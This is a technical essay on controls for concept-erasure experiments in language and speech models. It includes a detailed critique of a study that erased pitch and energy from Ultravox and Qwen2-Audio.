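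A gentler option is to draw directions from the differences between pairs of real hidden states and keep those whose removal changes the states by about as much as the pitch eraser does. This control matches the eraser in the number of directions removed and the size of the change, without producing extreme values. But many of these directions will carry information about the words, which a speech model needs for almost every task. So even if removing them does more harm than removing pitch, the model could still be using pitch.

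A third control fits the same eraser to shuffled labels. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization*, removing a direction learned from permuted labels left probe performance largely unchanged. This control tests the whole fitting procedure, including the code, but for LEACE it doesn't match the size of the real edit. LEACE chooses its direction after whitening the hidden states, and shuffled labels make that direction random, so the edit again removes about 1/d of the variance on average.

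Researchers also need to draw several random directions. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used one draw and repeated the training three times, which measures variation between training runs but not between random directions. Belrose and colleagues drew new directions for every batch of text and averaged the loss.

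Researchers should report the effects of the real and random edits separately, not as a ratio. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the two for 472 concept-model pairs. Removing the concept's direction reduced the measured separation by 66% on average, and the median ratio of this effect to the random one was 2,552. But the random effect is about 1/d, where d is the length of the hidden states, so doubling d doubles the ratio even if the concept is no more important. The share of random edits that have a smaller effect than the real edit doesn't have this problem.

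For an eraser that removes only pitch and energy, a control that deletes the same number of random directions would delete two out of thousands. Billa's random control deleted 159 directions to match an eraser for text.

### Probes for other information

Another way to find collateral damage is to probe for features that the eraser should have left intact. If the eraser targets pitch, these could include speech sounds, words and the speaker's accent.

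Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well erasing one feature leaves another intact. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it had to prefer "locks" to "lock". They erased whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, then used a probe to check whether the number of the nearer noun ("keys") had survived. Their score, selectivity, is 1 if the probe's output probabilities don't change and 0 if they change as much as possible. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different measure.) INLP and R-LACE both scored about 0.78, so both disturbed a feature they were supposed to leave intact. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

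They trained the probes on sentences in which the subject's grammatical number was independent of the nearer noun's. Otherwise, a probe for the nearer noun's number could have relied partly on the subject's, and erasing the subject's number would have changed the probe's output even if the erasure had removed nothing else. A probe for accent needs the same precaution if speakers with one accent tend to have higher voices.

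The probes must also be trained before the erasure, unlike those for a leakage check, which are trained afterwards. The network's later layers are frozen, so information about the words helps them only if it stays in the form they were trained to use. A probe trained after the erasure can adapt to the edited states and fail to detect the damage. Holsteg and colleagues' proof implies that a new linear classifier, trained without regularisation, would predict every other feature equally well after LEACE and after SAL, yet SAL did far more harm than LEACE in LLaMA.

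Erasing a feature unavoidably does some damage when its direction overlaps with another feature's. Suppose a network represents energy along a unit vector u and pitch along a unit vector v, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that deleting v with an orthogonal projection reduces the squared length of u to 1 − ρ², a loss of 36% when ρ is 0.6. Another linear edit can delete v and leave u intact, but it must stretch some other vectors by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and 2.3 when ρ is 0.9. LEACE keeps the total change small but doesn't guarantee that any particular feature survives.

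The damage can vary greatly between similar models, so finding that LEACE is harmless in one model doesn't show that it is harmless in another. In Holsteg and colleagues' test with gender stereotypes, factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" by 20.2 before LEACE and 16.3 after it in Llama 2 13B, but by 19.0 before and 7.7 after in Llama 3 8B.

### Restoring the feature with gold labels

If performance fell because the model lost the tags, giving the correct tags back should restore it. Elazar and colleagues appended a 32-number vector for the correct tag to each erased hidden state. They then trained these vectors and the output layer, keeping the rest of BERT frozen. Incomplete recovery suggests that the eraser removed something besides the tags.

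Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy with the correct labels was 96.8% after LEACE and 92.2% after INLP for fine-grained tags, and 96.6% and 87.1% for grammatical roles. The LEACE scores are above BERT's normal 94.1% because the labels and the extra training also help an intact model. Elazar and colleagues found that they raised intact BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, to about 97% or 98%. Compared with that range, recovery was nearly complete after LEACE, but the labels didn't fully restore accuracy after INLP.

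Only the restored scores are worth comparing. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to change the output module to add the labels, and LEACE's accuracy with the tags erased was then 0.6%, compared with 71.0% in the main experiment. Part of the apparent 96-point recovery therefore comes from repairing damage caused by the module change.

The test is lenient because it retrains a layer. INLP had removed more than four-fifths of the independent dimensions in the test data, yet accuracy recovered to 92.2%. Tags alone can't identify most words, so the retrained layer must have used the few remaining dimensions to identify them. Full recovery is therefore only weak evidence that erasure caused no collateral damage, though a failure to recover is good evidence that it did. Retraining with shuffled labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the tags.

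For pitch, a researcher can avoid retraining. If z is the true pitch of a slice of audio and z̄ the average pitch, the restored hidden state is

r(x) + s(z − z̄) / Var(z)

where r(x) is the erased state. This gives every coordinate its original covariance with pitch and leaves the later layers untouched. If performance returns when the researcher adds the correct pitch but not when the pitch values are shuffled between recordings, its loss probably came from pitch. This works most simply with an eraser at one layer, since further erasers would remove the restored pitch again.

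### A task known to need the feature

The controls so far guard against blaming the feature for damage with another cause. An eraser can also be too weak, which makes a model that relies on pitch appear not to use it. To check for this, the researcher can apply the eraser to a task that the model can't do without pitch. If performance doesn't drop on that task, an unchanged score on sarcasm isn't evidence of whether the model uses pitch.

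Canby and colleagues chose verb agreement for this reason. In English, the number of the subject is the only grammatical cue to whether the verb is singular or plural, and BERT picked the right form 98.6% of the time. They confirmed that BERT depends on this information by pushing hidden states towards the opposite number, which made it choose the wrong form nearly every time. Erasing number with INLP or R-LACE affected accuracy less consistently. The two methods also scored only 0.33 and 0.30 on completeness, which is 1 when a probe for the erased feature has no preference between singular and plural. These scores may be too low, because Canby and colleagues trained the probes only on unedited hidden states and then applied them to erased ones.

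This control is difficult to run on speech models. The obvious task is to ask which of two clips is higher in pitch, but Qwen2.5-Omni was not reliably better than guessing when Li and colleagues tried it, so erasure would have no performance to reduce. The version of Kimi-Audio that Ryu and Yanaka fine-tuned to 98.7% accuracy on rising and falling pitch would be a better choice. If the same kind of eraser reduced its accuracy to chance, that would show that the method can remove usable pitch information from a speech model, but not that an eraser fitted to a different model is equally thorough.

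### A task known not to need the feature

The opposite check uses a task that doesn't depend on the erased feature. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small model to translate English into Japanese, then used LEACE to remove information about sentence structure from every layer. The model became much worse at translating sentences with unfamiliar structures. To test whether the erasure had also damaged information about words, they used a linear classifier to translate individual content words from the encoder's output, a task that doesn't require information about structure.

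Before erasure, the classifier translated all the content words correctly in 90.1% of sentences. Removing phrase boundaries lowered this score to 88.8%, and removing grammatical relations lowered it to 90.0%. Kumon and Yanaka had also extracted parts of the model that handled unfamiliar structures better. For two of these parts, removing phrase boundaries lowered the score from 87.9% to 83.8% and from 88.0% to 81.2%. The spread between training runs was about 5 points, so these drops are uncertain, but they are large enough that erasure may have done some damage to those two parts.

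This check is limited because a separate classifier did the word translation, and the model's own decoder may have had more trouble with the edited states. A speech model can do the irrelevant task itself, for example by transcribing the recording or identifying its topic, neither of which should require pitch in English. The task should also be hard enough to reveal damage. If the model identifies topics correctly 99% of the time and by a wide margin, its score may not change even though the eraser has disturbed the hidden states enough to affect a harder judgement, such as detecting sarcasm.

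Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, made the check stricter by testing tasks whose labels are correlated with the feature. In one case, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the feature was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of the feature, so the feature could not help it predict the labels. Erasing the feature should then have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

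INLP reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the erased feature and the task label were correlated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation words. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions. The probe inside INLP causes this damage. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can put weight on features that belong to the task even when the erased feature alone would let it score 100%. Deleting the probe's direction then removes some of the information needed for the task.

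Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment with artificial sentences, the classifier had to detect number words, and the erased feature was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall at the seventh round of erasure. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points. INLP had mixed the two features, so a classifier that had ignored length now depended on it.

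LEACE can fail this kind of test too, even though it doesn't delete the probe's direction. Suppose the hidden state is (t + n, p), where t is +1 for sarcastic recordings and −1 for sincere ones, n is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and p is +1 for low voices and −1 for high ones. The later layers use only the sign of the first number, so they ignore pitch, and they are right 97.7% of the time.

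If both classes are equally common and p equals t in 80% of recordings, the correlation between them is 0.6. The first number then covaries with pitch, so LEACE turns the hidden state into (t + n − 0.6p, 0). Accuracy falls to 83.0%, although the model never used pitch. In a real hidden state with thousands of other dimensions, deleting one random direction would barely change accuracy, so a control that deletes an equal number of random directions would wrongly support the claim that the model uses pitch.

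The solution is to fit the eraser on recordings in which pitch and sarcasm are unrelated, such as a sample with equal numbers of high and low voices in each class. In the example, the first number then has no covariance with pitch, LEACE deletes only p, and accuracy stays at 97.7%. The leakage check should also use a balanced sample, because in the original recordings a new probe could still predict low pitch from sarcasm, even if the hidden state didn't record pitch itself.

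## A worked case: erasing pitch and energy from Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

Billa tested whether two speech language models use the pitch and energy they retain, and concluded that they mostly don't. The published figures are detailed enough to check that conclusion against several of these controls, and they support it less well than the small losses on emotion and sarcasm suggest.

### The experiment

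The erasure was part of a comparison between speech language models and cascades. Billa paired Ultravox with a cascade made of Whisper and the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that any difference in their answers would come from how the audio reached the language model. The two systems gave nearly the same answers about news topics (kappa 0.93) but agreed much less about emotion (kappa 0.56). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Billa then used LEACE to find out what information the models' answers depended on.

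Three of the five tasks can be done from the words alone. In AG News the model names the topic of a news story, in SST-2 it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in CommonsenseQA it answers multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. These datasets contain only text, so Billa converted them to speech with synthetic voices. The other two tasks use real recordings, and the way a line is spoken can matter. In MELD the model names the emotion in a line from the television series *Friends*, and in MUStARD it decides whether a line from a television show is sarcastic. Billa used 690 clips for MUStARD and 1,000 examples for each of the other tasks.

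Billa edited nine of each language model's 32 layers at once, ranging from layer 0 to layer 31. The acoustic eraser removed two directions at each layer, for pitch and energy together. Three other erasers targeted text. One removed 49 directions that predict the characters of the transcript in order, and another removed 48 directions that predict how often each character occurs. The third and largest removed 159 directions, and the random control removed 159 random directions to match. Billa left out LEACE's mean term.

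| Model and edit | AG News | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA | MELD (emotion) | MUStARD (sarcasm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultravox, unmodified | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Ultravox, pitch and energy erased | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% | 53.2% |
| Ultravox, 159 random directions removed | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, unmodified | 80.6% | 83.0% | 63.6% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
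| Qwen2-Audio, pitch and energy erased | 75.1% | 79.1% | 57.1% | 25.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, 159 random directions removed | 74.0% | 79.5% | 51.0% | 19.1% | 50.0% |

The largest text eraser reduced accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.3% on every task in Ultravox, and to 0.0% on every task in Qwen2-Audio.

### Billa's conclusion

Linear probes could still predict pitch and energy at the last layer Billa tested, but Ultravox lost only 3.1 percentage points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm when both were erased. Billa concludes that the information is available but largely unused, and attributes this to what training rewards rather than to the limits of the architecture. Qwen2-Audio lost 18.0 points on emotion, which Billa interprets as a sign that it partly uses acoustic information. That would also fit its lower agreement with a cascade.

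Billa proposes three remedies: training on pairs of recordings that differ only in prosody, adding a loss that encourages separate acoustic representations, and giving acoustic information its own pathway through the model. The experiment involves no training, so it doesn't test any of them. The best support for the claim about training is that Fixie.ai trained Ultravox to match the output of a model that receives only words. The *Model Card for Ultravox* lists evaluations of translation, speech recognition, reasoning and noise detection, but none of emotion or sarcasm.

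Billa acknowledges that synthetic voices have less natural prosody than real ones, and that neither linear probes nor LEACE can detect information encoded nonlinearly. The internal analysis covers only two of the study's four speech models, because Gemini is available only through an API and Phi-4-multimodal has a different design. MELD scores fell under the random edit as well as the acoustic one, so Billa advises caution about any effect of erasure on that task. This caution applies to Qwen2-Audio's 18.0-point loss, which is still the main evidence that the model uses acoustic information.

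### Larger losses on tasks that need only the words

Erasing pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's scores by 12.9 points on AG News, 15.7 on SST-2 and 19.6 on CommonsenseQA. These drops are three to six times as large as those on emotion and sarcasm, even though a transcript is enough to tell a sports story from a business story.

This result is awkward for Billa's conclusion. Either the losses show that Ultravox uses pitch and energy, so it doesn't ignore acoustic information, or they come from damage to something else, so the eraser is too imprecise for its effects to measure use. The loss of only 3.1 points in emotion accuracy is weak support for the conclusion, because the MELD baseline makes that accuracy a poor measure. If it were reliable, the small loss would be a good argument that Ultravox makes little real use of pitch, since damage should lower the emotion score too.

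Billa lists among the study's limitations that synthetic speech may understate what prosody contributes, and cites the larger losses on synthetic tasks as support. This reasoning seems backwards, because if synthetic voices carry less useful prosody, erasing pitch should cause smaller losses on those tasks. Qwen2-Audio was also tested on the synthetic tasks and lost only 5.5, 3.9 and 6.5 points, so the voices alone can't explain Ultravox's losses.

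If Billa fitted the erasers mostly on synthetic voices, the erasers may have removed pitch thoroughly from those voices but much less thoroughly from television recordings, which often have background noise and laughter. Ultravox could then have kept usable pitch on the two tasks where pitch should help. LEACE can leave information behind in data it was not fitted on, as Naowarat and colleagues found in HuBERT and a fine-tuned version of BERT. Billa reports probes for text after the erasure but gives no R² for pitch or energy, so the results don't show how much of either remained.

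The missing mean term may explain some of the damage, since leaving it out adds a constant shift at each of the nine layers. The size of the shift depends on how far the average hidden state lies along the directions the eraser measures, which could easily differ between Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Billa dropped the term to stop the models collapsing during text generation, which implies that the erasers also edited the positions where the models generate their answers.

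A simple control would test this explanation. For a single feature, the edit

x − s · (w·μ) / (w·s)

applies the constant shift but leaves all the variation in pitch in place. Here μ is the average hidden state, s holds the covariances with pitch and w holds the probe's weights. If this edit alone cost Ultravox 13 to 20 points on the word tasks, pitch would have nothing to do with those losses.

It is also possible that the erased directions help the model recognise words. Vocal fold vibration helps distinguish *b* from *p*, and energy marks syllables and pauses. An eraser fitted on labels that include unvoiced or silent frames could remove these distinctions along with pitch and loudness. Ultravox would then be using acoustic information, but to recognise the words rather than how the speaker said them.

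Billa tested whether erasure damaged text information by measuring how well a probe could recover the characters of the transcript. In Ultravox, acoustic erasure changed the share of characters recovered by less than 3 percentage points, and Billa infers that it disrupts something other than text. But the test could detect little damage in the early layers, because the probe recovered few characters there even before erasure (3% at layer 0, none at layer 8 and 7% at layer 16). The test is more informative at layer 31, where the probe recovered 20% before erasure.

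### Low baselines on emotion and sarcasm

Half of the clips in MUStARD are sarcastic, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. Ultravox started only 7.2 points above that, so the four-point loss from erasing pitch and energy removed more than half of its margin.

The next table shows each score minus the accuracy a model could get without the recording. For most tasks, that baseline is the accuracy of guessing. For MELD, it is the accuracy of always answering "neutral", the correct label for 1,256 of the 2,610 lines in the test set (48.1%). Billa's 1,000 examples may have a slightly different mix of labels.

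| Task | Score without the recording | Ultravox's margin, before and after | Qwen2-Audio's margin, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 25% | 57.9, then 45.0 | 55.6, then 50.1 |
| SST-2 | about 50% | 36.1, then 20.4 | 33.0, then 29.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 50.4, then 30.8 | 43.6, then 37.1 |
| MUStARD | 50% | 7.2, then 3.2 | 2.8, then 0.0 |
| MELD | 48.1% | −7.3, then −10.4 | −4.6, then −22.6 |

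As a share of the margin, Ultravox lost more on sarcasm (56%) than on any of the word tasks (22% to 43%). That loss is too large to call negligible, but it doesn't prove that Ultravox uses pitch to detect sarcasm, because it amounts to about 28 clips and sampling error could account for a good part of it. Qwen2-Audio lost its whole margin on sarcasm, which was only about 19 clips. It scored exactly 50.0% under both the acoustic and the random edit, as it would if it had given the same answer to every clip.

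On emotion, both unmodified models scored below the 48.1% that a program would get by always answering "neutral". A model that scores below 48.1% can still recognise some emotions, because it may label angry and joyful lines correctly while mislabelling neutral ones. But accuracy can't distinguish such a model from one that recognises nothing. A model could ignore the recording, answer "neutral" at random 81% of the time and otherwise pick one of the six other emotions. It would score about 40.8%, the same as Ultravox before the erasure. If it answered "neutral" 74% of the time, it would score 37.7%, the same as Ultravox afterwards.

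Ultravox's small loss on MELD could therefore mean that the model didn't recognize emotion before or after the erasure. It could also mean that the erasure destroyed real recognition, but the edited model answered "neutral" often enough to make up most of the lost points. Qwen2-Audio's fall from 43.5% to 25.5% could come partly from answering "neutral" less often. Averaging recall over the seven emotions would settle this, because any model that ignores the recording scores 14.3% on that measure, however often it answers "neutral".

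Qwen2-Audio also performed well below its published level on this task in Billa's study. Chu and colleagues report 55.3% on MELD's test set, 11.8 points above Billa's baseline and 7.2 above always answering "neutral". Differences in the prompt, the model version, the choice of examples or the way of scoring free-text answers could each explain why Billa's figure is lower. If Billa's prompt made Qwen2-Audio rely less on the voice, the erasure experiment would have had less use of prosody to detect.

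Baseline scores also vary within the study. The unmodified Ultravox scored 82.9% on AG News and 70.4% on CommonsenseQA in the erasure experiment, but 86.7% and 66.9% in a separate experiment. These differences are about as large as the losses on emotion and sarcasm. They matter less if Billa compared the edited and unmodified models on the same recordings, but they show that small changes in a test can move a score by three or four points.

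### The random control and the overlap with text

Erasing pitch and energy lowered Qwen2-Audio's emotion score by 18.0 points, and removing random directions lowered it by 24.4. The two drops aren't comparable, because the acoustic eraser removed only two directions at each layer and the random edit removed 159. The random edit is a control for the largest text eraser, and the study has no matching control for the acoustic one. Without that control, the study can't apply the usual rule for amnesic probing, under which a larger drop from random removal would leave no evidence that the model uses either feature.

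Erasing two random directions out of about 4,096 would almost certainly do far less harm than the acoustic eraser, since even the larger random edit in *LEACE* left LLaMA 7B's prediction loss unchanged. That difference would prove little, because the acoustic eraser also makes a much larger edit, especially with the constant shift added. A fair control would move the hidden states as far as the acoustic eraser does, including the shift.

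In Qwen2-Audio, both edits reduce performance least on sarcasm, then on sentiment, topics and common sense, and by far the most on emotion. This shared order suggests that the 18.0-point loss has much to do with how easily any disturbance disrupts the model's answers about emotion, and perhaps little to do with pitch.

In Ultravox, removing 159 random directions lowered the emotion score by 21.9 points, while erasing pitch and energy, which removes two directions, lowered it by 3.1. The order reversed on AG News and SST-2, where the random edit lowered scores by 4.0 and 1.5 points and erasing pitch and energy lowered them by 12.9 and 15.7, three to ten times as much. Either the two directions carry something that Ultravox needs, or removing them causes a severe shift.

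Billa calls the random edit's effect on the word tasks negligible, citing the losses on AG News and SST-2. The effect wasn't negligible on CommonsenseQA, where the random edit lowered Ultravox's score by 11.8 points and Qwen2-Audio's by 12.6.

Billa points out a further problem with Qwen2-Audio. At layer 8, the acoustic eraser reduced the readability of text by as much as 0.25. The probe had recovered 49% of characters there, so the eraser removed about half of the readable text. Because acoustic and text information overlap, Qwen2-Audio may have lost accuracy on emotion because it understood the words less well. Its scores on AG News and SST-2 fell by only a few points, so it still understood most of what it heard. But a few keywords are enough to identify a story about football, while the emotion in a short line of dialogue can depend on a single word.

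### Zero accuracy after erasing text

The fall to 0% on SST-2 after text erasure is far more likely to mean that the models stopped giving recognisable answers than that they had the information to answer correctly and consistently gave the wrong answer. SST-2 has two possible answers, so a model with no information about the review would be right about half the time, whether it answered at random or always answered "positive". Billa interprets the collapse as proof that text representations are causally necessary for both models, but it is too complete to show that.

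The number of directions removed can't be the whole reason, since removing 159 random directions left both models able to answer. In Qwen2-Audio, removing just 49 text directions brought four of the five tasks to 0.0%. A language model has to represent the words it is about to write, and the directions that predict a transcript's characters may well help do this too. The text erasers therefore removed something the models need to produce an answer. The result doesn't show whether the models answer from a transcript-like representation of the recording, which a claim about hidden cascades requires.

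Partial failures of this kind could affect the other results, because each unreadable answer counts as an error even if the model had the right information. With the 48-direction text eraser, Ultravox scored 34.5% on sarcasm. If its readable answers were right half the time, about 31% of its answers were unreadable. The acoustic eraser may have caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Publishing the share of valid answers under each edit would show whether this happened.

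### What the experiment supports

The results support only the fairly narrow claim that, with Billa's prompts, erasing two directions at nine layers changed Ultravox's overall accuracy on emotion and sarcasm by just a few points. Ultravox may well ignore prosody, but its training objective is better evidence for this than the erasure. The results would probably have been similar if the model made modest use of pitch and the eraser missed some of the pitch information, or if low baselines hid the effect.

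It remains unclear whether Qwen2-Audio uses pitch and energy. The 18.0-point loss is large, but damage to text, a change in how often the model answers "neutral" and the general fragility of its MELD score could each explain part of it. Erasing both features together also can't show which one matters, so erasing them separately in both models would be an easy improvement to the experiment.

### Running the test again

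A new version of the experiment should start with recordings in which the words alone don't reveal the answer. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) used three such collections to study four newer speech models. IViE has questions and statements with the same or nearly the same words, while CREMA-D and VESUS have speakers saying the same sentences with different emotions. The researchers didn't test a model on any collection it had been trained on. They also asked each question in several phrasings and took the majority answer, which makes the result less dependent on one prompt.

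Their study includes a check that should come before any erasure. They tested each model on the transcript alone, on the recording, and on the transcript with a written note of how the speaker said it. From the recall in the three conditions they computed

recovery = (recording − transcript alone) / (transcript with note − transcript alone)

Recovery is 0% if the recording adds nothing to the words, and 100% if it helps as much as being told the answer in writing.

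| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | left out | 59% |

DeSTA2.5-Audio, like Ultravox, has a Whisper encoder and uses Llama 3.1 8B as its language model. It answered "statement" for every clip in IViE unless the note told it otherwise, so erasing pitch could not have lowered its accuracy there. Audio Flamingo 3, by contrast, benefits greatly from the recordings in CREMA-D, and that benefit can't come from the words, so it is a good positive control for an eraser. Erasing pitch and energy might not lower its score all the way to the level of the transcript, since voice quality and timing also convey emotion.

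Billa's matched cascade could provide the transcript-only score for Ultravox. If Ultravox is no better than the cascade at detecting sarcasm, its 7.2-point margin probably comes from the words, and a drop in its score after erasure is more likely to come from damage to other information than from the loss of prosody.

The erasers should cover every layer of the language model, including the 23 that Billa left unedited. A researcher should fit them in sequence, using many speakers and the same kind of recordings as the test. Editing only the audio positions would let the researcher keep the mean term without disturbing the written answer, but pitch could leak into the prompt's positions.

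EleutherAI's library documentation, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, describes ready-made code for editing every layer, but only for LLaMA and GPT-NeoX models. Ultravox's language model is in the LLaMA family, so adapting the code should be fairly simple. Qwen2-Audio would need its own version.

For the multiple-choice tasks, the researcher should compare the model's scores for the allowed answers instead of interpreting free text, so that trouble generating text isn't mistaken for trouble understanding. The random control should remove two directions and match the acoustic edit in size, and the researcher should run the shift-only edit alongside it. The researcher should also keep the word tasks to check for damage. New probes for pitch and energy, trained and tested separately on synthetic and natural speech, would show whether the eraser worked equally well on both.

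Suppose the eraser then lowered Audio Flamingo 3's recall on CREMA-D most of the way to its transcript-only score, without affecting the model's transcription of the same clips. If an eraser built the same way removed all readable pitch and energy from Ultravox without changing its answers, that would be much stronger evidence than Billa's that Ultravox retains both features without using them.

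## What a small loss of accuracy shows and does not show

Suppose a researcher reran Billa's experiment with a better eraser and matched controls, and Ultravox again lost only a few points. The result would support only the narrow claim that the rest of the network does about as well on this task, by this measure, when the linearly readable pitch is removed at these layers and positions. To conclude more broadly that the model does not use pitch, the researcher would have to rule out several other explanations for the small loss, most of which further measurements could reveal.

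### Sampling error

Even "about as well" depends on sampling error. Ultravox gave 408 correct answers to 1,000 MELD recordings before erasure and 377 afterwards, a loss of 3.1 percentage points. If these figures came from two separate sets of recordings, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.408 × 0.592 / 1000 + 0.377 × 0.623 / 1000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 7.4.

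If both versions of the model answer the same recordings, the comparison is more precise, because recordings that are easy or hard for both versions cancel out. Let b be the share of answers that change from right to wrong and c the share that change from wrong to right. The loss is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error is 1.0 point and the interval runs from a 1.1-point loss to a 5.1-point loss. If 30% switch, the standard error is 1.7 points and the interval runs from a 0.3-point gain to a 6.5-point loss.

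Billa reports only total accuracy under each edit, so the share of answers whose correctness changed is unknown. On SST-2, the same eraser lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 15.7 points, so it must have changed the correctness of at least 15.7% of the answers there, and a rate of 30% on MELD is quite possible. For the 690 sarcasm clips, a 30% rate gives an interval from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 8.1. Ultravox started only 7.2 points above guessing on that task, so the data would be compatible with both no effect and the loss of that whole margin.

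McNemar's test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. If B answers go from right to wrong and C go from wrong to right, the statistic is

(B − C)² / (B + C)

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If erasure turns 66 right answers wrong and corrects 35 wrong ones, the net loss is 31, the statistic is 9.5 and p is about 0.002. If it turns 166 right answers wrong and corrects 135, the net loss is still 31, but the statistic is 3.2 and p is about 0.07. Billa used this test to compare speech models with cascades, and it could also be applied to the erasure results if the individual answers were saved.

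### Equivalence margins

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used a probe to predict a language model's final answer from its hidden states just before the model mentioned a different candidate. In 353 cases, the probe was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing, and z was 1.70, below the threshold of 3 they had set in advance. In a broader set of 883 cases, it was right 23.2% of the time, against 18.7% for guessing, and z was 3.45, above the threshold. The probe's advantage over guessing was similar in both sets, and much of the difference in z came from the sample size. Han and colleagues therefore leave open whether the smaller set lacks the signal or is just too small to reveal it.

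To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest change that would still count as negligible. The test succeeds at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin of zero.

If 10% of answers changed correctness, the 90% interval for Ultravox's loss on MELD runs from 1.5 to 4.7 points, so the loss passes the test with a margin of 5 points. McNemar's test would also find a significant loss in that case. The two results are compatible because a loss can be real and still be smaller than 5 points. If 30% of answers changed correctness, the interval runs from 0.3 to 5.9 points and the loss fails the test. With a margin of 2 points, it fails in both cases.

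The margin should depend on how much the feature could contribute. A margin of 5 points is too wide for sarcasm, where Ultravox could lose more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing and still pass. But a narrow margin requires a lot of data. Suppose erasure switches 10% of answers between right and wrong but has no true effect on accuracy. A researcher would need about 2,100 recordings for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, or about 6,400 if 30% of answers switched. Recordings from the same speaker or scene resemble each other, so the real requirement is higher, and MUStARD is far too small to meet it.

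### Changes that accuracy misses

Accuracy can stay the same even when many of the model's answers change. If erasing pitch makes 150 right answers wrong and 150 wrong answers right, accuracy does not change and McNemar's test shows no effect. On a task with seven emotions, the model can also switch from one wrong label to another, which changes neither result.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from BERT and measured its accuracy at predicting missing words of each class. Accuracy fell from 88% to 21% on determiners such as "the", rose from 57% to 65% on prepositions, and didn't change on verbs. The percentages suggest small samples (they are consistent with 34 determiners and 23 prepositions), so the gain on prepositions could be noise, but the fall on determiners is far too large to be. In a text with few determiners, that fall would reduce average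 accuracy only slightly.

Pitch could easily have mixed effects of this kind. If Ultravox labels high voices "surprised" too readily, erasing pitch would correct its answers on some neutral lines and make it mislabel some surprised ones. Reporting the share of answers that changed and the recall for each emotion would reveal this. The researcher should also report the share that changed under a control edit of the same size, because general damage changes answers too.

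Answer probabilities are more sensitive than accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes. Suppose a model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.88 on a sarcastic clip, and erasing pitch lowers this to 0.73. The model still answers correctly, but the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) rises from 0.13 to 0.31. If this happened on every clip, the average log loss would more than double while accuracy stayed the same.

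Truong (2026) measured loss instead of accuracy for this reason in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, a study of how small networks respond to a disturbance during training. At the point of measurement, 61% of the networks' saved states had an accuracy below 1%, and 14% had an accuracy above 99%. The disturbed and undisturbed copies of most states would therefore have had the same accuracy, even where the disturbance had an effect.

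A measure more sensitive than accuracy also detects smaller damage, so it needs the same controls. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how far each edit moved BERT's probabilities over all words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags with LEACE gave a divergence of 0.19, while removing the same number of random directions gave 0.00 to two decimal places. If erasing pitch shifts a speech model's probabilities much more than a control of the same size does, but changes few answers, then the probabilities depend on something the eraser removed, even though it rarely determines the answer.

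### Tasks that could not have shown a loss

Erasing pitch can't lower accuracy on a task where the model gains nothing from pitch, either because the words are enough or because its accuracy is already close to chance. Comparing the unmodified model's score on the recording with its score on the transcript, as Peng and Nuchged did, would reveal either problem.

Billa's accuracy figures suggest that Ultravox's answers on MELD may come mostly from the words. In the main comparison, before any erasure, Ultravox named 39.8% of emotions correctly, while a cascade in which Qwen2.5-7B receives only Whisper's transcript scored 51.8%. The cascade uses a different language model, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy Ultravox lost by processing audio directly. But the cascade's score shows that a language model can match Ultravox's accuracy without information about pitch.

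The measurement can also be too weak to detect a signal, which can be tested by planting one. Han and colleagues added an artificial final-answer signal to the hidden states and found that their probe could detect it at a tenth of its full strength. An inability to detect signals of that form therefore does not explain the probe's poor performance on the real states, although the model could represent its answer in another form. The equivalent check for erasure is to erase pitch from a model that is known to need it for its task.

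### Pitch that survives the eraser

New probes can detect leakage and nonlinear traces of pitch, but probes that receive only one hidden state at a time can miss pitch information that the network stores across several slices of audio.

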